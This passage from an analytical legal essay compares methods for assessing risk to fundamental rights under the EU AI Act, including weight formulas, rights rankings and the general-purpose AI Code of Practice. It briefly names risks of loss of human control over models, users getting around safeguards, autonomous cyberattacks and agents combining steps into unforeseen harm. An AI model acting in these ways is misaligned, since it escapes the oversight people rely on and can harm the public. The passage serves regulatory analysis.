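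The necessity test could break the tie, but Novelli and colleagues don't apply it to the case. Under this test, a ban is necessary only if the duties for high-risk systems would protect defendants less well. If human oversight and checks on the data reliably catch wrong scores, the ban is unnecessary and the tool should be classed as high-risk. If the tool is too opaque for anyone to catch them, the ban passes the test.

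Alexy's own definition of Cy would bring part of this question into the formula. He defines the importance of protecting a value as the harm it would suffer without the restriction. When the alternative to a ban is high-risk treatment, the relevant harm is whatever remains after the high-risk duties are applied. If that harm is light, Cy is 1 and the ban scores 16, which makes it far too strict. If it is still severe, the ban scores 4 and passes. The assessor therefore needs to know how well the safeguards work in that court, and a good risk scenario can help to establish this.

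### How the scores affect the result

The scale doubles from 1 to 2 to 4 and then jumps to 16. Novelli and colleagues give no reason for skipping 8, and their own illustration of the formula, (16 × 4) / (8 × 2) = 4, includes an 8. Alexy's nine-step scale doubles throughout, from 1 to 256. A larger jump for a ban might be defensible, since prohibiting a system differs in kind from regulating it, but the choice changes results. If protecting culpability were only moderately important, with Cy at 2, a ban would score 8 and fail, whereas on a regular scale of 1, 2, 4 and 8 it would score 4 and pass.

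The upper limit matters just as much. Novelli and colleagues propose 4 as a reasonable limit for the numbers in their example, but they don't derive it from ALARP, case law or anything else. The ban on the reoffending tool would fail with a limit of 3, and it would pass with a limit of 8 even if protecting culpability were only moderately important.

A more basic problem is how to score Cy. The score is supposed to reflect the risk magnitude found in the first stage, which also determines the risk category. If an unacceptable risk gets a Cy of 16, a high risk 4, and so on, Cy always equals Ix, and when the abstract weights are equal the result is always 1. The second stage would then approve every category the first stage produced. Novelli and colleagues avoid this by giving culpability a score of 4 in a scenario they rate as unacceptable, but they don't explain why protecting culpability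 is severely important and not of major importance.

Ix has the opposite problem because it doesn't vary with the scenario. A ban scores 16 whether the system is the only way to achieve its purpose or has a close substitute. If judges could estimate reoffending nearly as well without the tool, banning it would reduce public safety very little, but the ban would still score 16.

The result also depends on how many values the assessor includes. The scenario for the reoffending tool lists equality and the right to a defence among the exposed values, but the calculation uses only culpability. If the assessor adds equality with the same scores and sums the two products in the denominator, the ban scores 64 / 32 = 2 and high-risk treatment scores 16 / 32 = 0.5, so only the ban passes. Adding a second served value, such as an efficient trial, with the same scores as the first brings the results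 back to 4 and 1. Fundamental rights overlap, so an assessor could shift the balance by listing one concern under two names.

Finally, for simplicity, Novelli and colleagues omit the reliability of the evidence from Alexy's formula, although it matters for new technology. The full formula multiplies each side by 1 if the evidence behind it is certain, 1/2 if it is plausible and 1/4 if it is only not evidently false. If it is certain that a ban would interfere with safety but only plausible that the tool endangers culpability, the ban scores 64 / (16 × 1/2) = 8 and fails, while high-risk treatment scores 2 and passes.

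Restoring the variable would therefore separate the two categories, but it would also favour systems whose harms nobody has studied. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that regulators should instead resolve uncertainty in favour of precaution. An assessor would have to choose between these approaches before using the full formula.

### Whether rights can be measured

All of these calculations assume that safety and culpability can go into the same fraction. Several legal theorists deny this. Jürgen Habermas holds that courts have no rational standards for weighing principles and so do it arbitrarily or out of habit. Bernhard Schlink holds that the weighing ultimately comes down to subjective decisions. Alexy responds to both. T. Alexander Aleinikoff objects that the interests on the two sides have no common measure. For instance, an insult and an order to pay damages seem to have nothing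 in common that a court could compare.

Alexy replies that courts compare how much the insult and the payment each matter from the standpoint of the constitution, rather than comparing the two directly. Courts also give reasons that others can examine and dispute. A shared standpoint and a rough scale are enough to make the two comparable. He uses numbers only to illustrate judgements such as "light" or "serious". He thinks constitutional law cannot support a continuous scale from 0 to 1, and that even three grades are sometimes too many to tell apart.

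This is a good defence of weighing, but it gives less support to a numerical limit. Alexy needs to know only which side is heavier, and when the abstract weights are equal, any scale that keeps the grades in order is enough for that. Novelli and colleagues also need to know by how much, because their upper limit depends on the distance between grades. The missing 8 therefore affects their method but would not affect Alexy's basic comparison.

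Malgieri and Santos (2025) take a middle position in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*. They argue that it is a mistake to reduce rights to quantifiable losses, since rights protect human dignity and some of the harm falls on whole communities. Economic and medical harms are the easiest to count, so they crowd out harms to privacy or free expression.

Malgieri and Santos still think assessors can and should measure interference with rights, because it comes in degrees. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life, filming them there interferes more, and filming them at home through a window interferes even more. The EU's Court of Justice also speaks of measuring how serious an interference is and checking that the public interest behind it is important enough.

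The paper's own method rates an interference as low, medium or high on several parameters, including how serious it is under the law, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, how society and the affected groups see it, and how it affects people's lives. A person then judges the case as a whole, because the parameters depend on one another and no simple calculation can combine them.

These parameters could give the scores for Cy some of the content they lack. For example, wrongly prolonged detention would score high on the reversibility parameter because the lost time can't be given back. But Malgieri and Santos offer little support for the abstract weights. They note that the European Convention on Human Rights sets no explicit hierarchy of rights, although the Strasbourg court has singled out the right to life and the ban on torture as especially fundamental. The choice of weights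 can determine the outcome of a case. If culpability had an abstract weight of 16 instead of 4, the ban on the reoffending tool would score 1 and high-risk treatment 0.25, so only the ban would pass.

Novelli and colleagues anticipate much of this. They say they use numbers for clarity and to help decision-makers avoid serious imbalances. An assessor could replace the numbers with rankings, for instance by preferring an option that is better for one value and no worse for the others. They also cite the economist Amartya Sen for the view that people who cannot fully compare the values at stake can still choose rationally by reasoning systematically from the information they have.

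Sen's point counters the claim that weighing must be arbitrary, but rankings cannot produce a ratio, so the range from 1 to 4 would no longer apply. Novelli and colleagues would need another definition of gross disproportion, such as a gap of two or more grades between the interference and the importance of protection. The interference from banning the reoffending tool is one grade above the importance of protecting culpability, and the interference from high-risk treatment is at the same grade. Both options would pass this test too, and the choice between them still depends on how well the safeguards work.

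## Assessing a general-purpose model across many uses

Unlike the reoffending tool, a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has many uses. The same model can draft contracts, answer patients' questions and write software. Novelli and colleagues argue that classifying risk by field of use fails for such models, because nobody can tell which values a model will affect if its uses can't be foreseen. An early amendment to the AI Act would have classed all of these models as high-risk. Novelli and colleagues think that treating them all the same might hold back the industry, and that risk scenarios seem to be the only way to regulate them in any detail.

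The argument is weaker than it seems, because an assessor also needs to know the use to build a scenario. If a use really is unforeseeable, only someone who has already chosen it, normally the deployer, can describe it. Scenarios are therefore more helpful for assessing a particular use of a model than for helping the provider decide, before release, which safeguards to build in.

### A language model, determinant by determinant

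The 2023 opinion piece applies the method's first stage to a language model built for dialogue, of the kind that ChatGPT made popular.

| Determinant | Drivers for a dialogue model |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Opacity; the size of the dataset; poor or misused training data |
| Exposure | Copyright in the training data; the privacy of the people it describes |
| Vulnerability | Ethnicity, gender, wealth, age, education |
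| Response | Standards for data, transparency, checks for bias, human oversight, differential privacy |

The hazard drivers can compound and lead to discrimination, and the vulnerability drivers make some people more susceptible to discrimination or misinformation. Differential privacy adds noise to the training data so that an attacker cannot extract personal information from the model. In the example, public safety is a value the model is meant to advance. Outside the model, poor liability rules could add to the risk, and strict rules on sources of training data could weaken competition.

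The example has no numbers. It also doesn't specify a deployer, users or a task, so it is not yet a scenario by the method's own standard. The same entries would fit both a cinema's booking assistant and a chatbot that advises patients whether to go to hospital.

The 2024 article works through only one example, the reoffending tool, and has no rule for combining scenarios. Suppose a model is minimal-risk when it translates menus, high-risk when it marks exams and unacceptable when it scores citizens' behaviour. The article does not specify whether the model should get the highest of these levels, an average, or no level of its own, which would leave each deployer responsible for its own use.

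### Ranking rights in each scenario

Ferrigno and colleagues offer a way of combining scenarios. Their procedure, illustrated with a language model that generates legal texts, runs as follows:

1. Divide the model's general purpose into families of uses, such as judicial decision-making and legislative drafting.
2. List the scenarios in each family. For judicial decision-making, these include summarising documents, finding earlier cases and predicting judgments.
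3. Describe each scenario by its facts, and identify the legal obligations and fundamental rights it involves.
4. Record which of these rights the scenario promotes and which it demotes. Some may be neither.
5. Rank the rights for that scenario, where there is a basis for ranking them.
6. Work out which rights prevail.

Small changes in the facts can alter the fourth step. In one example, a university uses AI to help allocate scholarships. If students consent and the university stores as little data as possible, the scenario promotes privacy, non-discrimination and dignity. If the university skips consent but uses a transparent system that selects students based on low income, the scenario promotes social assistance and demotes privacy. If the system selects on academic performance instead, the scenario promotes merit and still demotes privacy.

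The ranking applies only to the scenario being assessed, so the assessor does not need the weight formula's fixed abstract weights. The assessor adopts the highest-ranked right that the scenario does not demote, along with any lower-ranked right that does not conflict with it.

These conclusions are provisional because Ferrigno and colleagues use defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion stands until new information overturns it. For example, police use of facial recognition might be justified while it clearly improves public safety and a less intrusive tool would not work. Evidence that the system is biased against minorities would defeat that justification. They also want each balancing exercise to produce a rule for later cases with the same relevant facts. This could save a great deal of work for a model with thousands of similar uses.

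Their main worked case is a lethal pandemic. A provider has to train an AI system quickly and uses clinical data without the patients' consent. Ferrigno and colleagues rank privacy first and public health second. The scenario demotes privacy, so the assessor moves down the list and adopts public health. (One line of the printed example has the scenario not demoting privacy, but this must be a misprint, since the conclusion depends on the opposite.)

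Ferrigno, Billi and colleagues' three-page paper *Normative Risk Assessment in the AI Act* (2025) introduces DLRisk, a formal framework for this kind of reasoning. It uses defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions that allows for exceptions. DLRisk orders rights, identifies the facts that trigger a demotion and detects collisions between rights and the contexts of use. It is intended to explain the trade-offs in a way that a provider or regulator can follow. The abstract describes the reasoning as qualitative.

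### A score for the whole model

To compare sets of uses, Ferrigno and colleagues turn the rankings into a number. A right ranked x-th out of y counts y/x. The assessor adds this amount if the scenario leads to the right being chosen and subtracts it if the scenario demotes the right:

Score = sum of y/x for chosen rights − sum of y/x for demoted rights

The sums include every scenario, and a general-purpose model's score is the total across all its families of uses. Legal risk is lowest when the provider designs the AI for the set of uses with the highest score.

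The pandemic case involves two rights, so y is 2. Privacy, ranked first and demoted, counts 2/1 = 2. Public health, ranked second and chosen, counts 2/2 = 1. The score is 1 − 2 = −1.

The remaining observations in this subsection are new and do not come from Ferrigno and colleagues. The score of −1 counts against a use that the reasoning rules accepted. This happens whenever a scenario demotes the top-ranked right and the assessor adopts only the second, because y/2 is always less than y.

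The sign of the score also depends on a disputable ranking. Elsewhere in the chapter, Ferrigno and colleagues give an example in which health matters more than data protection because life is at risk. If the assessor ranks public health first for that reason, the pandemic case scores 2 − 1 = +1, even though the patients, data and disease are the same.

A longer list can have the same effect. Suppose the assessor ranks four rights, the scenario demotes the first, and the assessor adopts the other three. The score is 4/2 + 4/3 + 4/4 − 4, or about +0.33. Adding minor rights to the bottom of the list can therefore make a use pass that would otherwise fail, just as adding values can change the result of the weight formula.

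Because the scores add up, minimising risk means dropping every use with a negative score. A provider with several uses would drop the pandemic system under its first ranking, however many lives it might save. If that were the provider's only use, it would stay, because the definition does not allow an empty set and so leaves out the option of not releasing the system at all.

For general-purpose models, the definition seems to select whole families of uses rather than individual ones. Suppose summarising documents scores 1, finding cases scores 1 and predicting judgments scores −3. Together these judicial uses total −1, so the definition would exclude all three, even though excluding only prediction would leave a total of 2.

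The score also leaves out likelihood, severity and the number of people affected, so a use with ten users counts as much as one with ten million. People can also still try a use that the provider has dropped from the design. The provider can train the model to refuse some requests, but has much less control once anyone can download and modify it.

### How the adopted Act classifies models

The adopted AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately, in Articles 51 to 55. Faroldi (2026) points out in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* that these articles do not require an intended purpose. If someone builds a recruitment system on such a model, the ordinary high-risk rules can still apply to that system. The Act thus assesses the model and its uses at two levels, an option that Novelli and colleagues overlook.

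Article 53 sets transparency and copyright duties for all providers of general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, according to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm AKD. Article 3(65), which Faroldi quotes, defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale.

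The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A provider can calculate this figure before anyone has used the model. But the figure is only a rough guide to capability, and the capabilities achieved with a given amount of computing change over time. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the duties for models with systemic risk. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, let providers contest the presumption quickly and consider measures of capability.

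### Scenarios and acceptable risk in the Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet these duties, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to develop risk scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. Providers decide how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be.

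The next steps resemble the first stage of Novelli and colleagues' method. Under the Code's full text, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, providers model the paths to harm and estimate its probability and severity. They may use a matrix, and the estimate may be qualitative. Some of the risk sources the Code lists also roughly correspond to the four determinants, including dangerous capabilities, the number of users, the vulnerability of the environment and the level of human oversight.

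However, the scenarios start from a harm and describe how the model could cause it, whereas Novelli and colleagues start from a use and assess what it might harm. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

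To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the provider defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. In a template by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one example of an unacceptable tier is a model that lacks adequate safeguards and can autonomously carry out cyberattacks at a specified level of sophistication. The provider adds a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the chance that tests have underestimated the model or that users will get around its safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

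The provider must also show that the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, but the Code has no rule for combining the separate risks into that judgement. The 2024 article leaves much the same problem open.

Benefits have no explicit place in deciding whether a risk is acceptable. When a provider judges a model's biological risk, it makes no allowance for the model's potential to speed up the search for new drugs. But a recital encourages safeguards that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical capabilities, so benefits can influence the choice of safeguard. Defensive uses might also count indirectly, because the balance between attack and defence is one of the listed sources of risk. This role for benefits is still much narrower than the weighing of values in the second stage of Novelli and colleagues' method.

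Touzet and colleagues welcome the Code's call for risk modelling but explain that measuring capabilities is not enough, because a capability is a source of risk whose effect depends on who uses it, against what target and by what route. A test score should therefore be an input to a risk model. The Code allows providers to include risk estimates in their tiers, but capabilities are the only thing the tiers must include.

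Touzet and colleagues also suggest dividing the work differently. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the work, and regulators would compare the results with limits on risk set in advance for society as a whole. Under the Code, each provider proposes and justifies its own criteria. Common limits would make results easier to compare, but would still require a decision about how much risk society should accept, which Touzet and colleagues leave to policymakers.

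### Proportionality in testing

Proportionality enters the rules for general-purpose models mainly through the question of how much testing a regulator may demand. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, address it in an article in *Science*. Several of them work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. They apply three tests with nearly the same names as Alexy's:

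- An evaluation is suitable if it gives enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous.
- It is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less of a burden.
- It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh the information it provides.

Their example is a malicious user who wants a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval, a cheap test that points the model to code with planted flaws. A model that fails this test is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, but passing it is only weak evidence that the model would succeed. If the regulator sees signs of higher risk, it could require BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, or CyberGym, which covers more flaws and appears to cost the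 most.

The last of the three tests resembles gross disproportion, but it compares the cost of an evaluation with what the evaluation reveals. It doesn't consider the model's benefits, so an evaluation can be proportionate whether or not restricting the model would be. Mougan and colleagues set no numerical limit either. They say the information from different evaluations has several dimensions, and the final choice requires normative judgement as well as evidence.

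They also suggest that assessors limit the number of scenarios by studying a few that represent a much wider range. This is more realistic for a general-purpose model than listing every use, but the quality of the results depends on how well the chosen scenarios represent the rest.

### The harms each approach was built to catch

Suppose an employer uses a language model to rank job applicants, and it marks down people with foreign-sounding names. Novelli and colleagues designed their method for this kind of harm, in which a known group faces a threat to specific rights in one setting. Ferrigno and colleagues' procedure would also record that the system demotes equality and compare this with whatever the system promotes.

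The Code lists discrimination among the risks that providers should consider. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can be biased too, so the Act's rules for high-risk recruitment systems would probably cover this harm instead.

Suppose someone uses the same model to help make a biological weapon. The Code was designed for this case, and has providers test the model with techniques at least as good as those a relevant attacker could use. A method that relies on deployers to describe their own uses would miss this use, because an attacker would not describe theirs. Even if the provider wrote the scenario, Novelli and colleagues' matrix would rate a major harm with a likelihood below 20% as only limited risk. Ferrigno and colleagues' score might lead the provider to drop the use, but an attacker could still attempt it.

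AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little supervision, are hard to assess with any of these approaches. Faroldi argues that an agent can combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful course of action that no developer anticipated, and that the Act's definition of systemic risk still depends on someone foreseeing the harm. For agents in restricted settings, Faroldi suggests estimating how likely they are to break fixed constraints, such as a ban on deception, which an assessor can state without knowing the exact use. But this estimate requires a sufficiently closed environment, which a truly general agent does not have.
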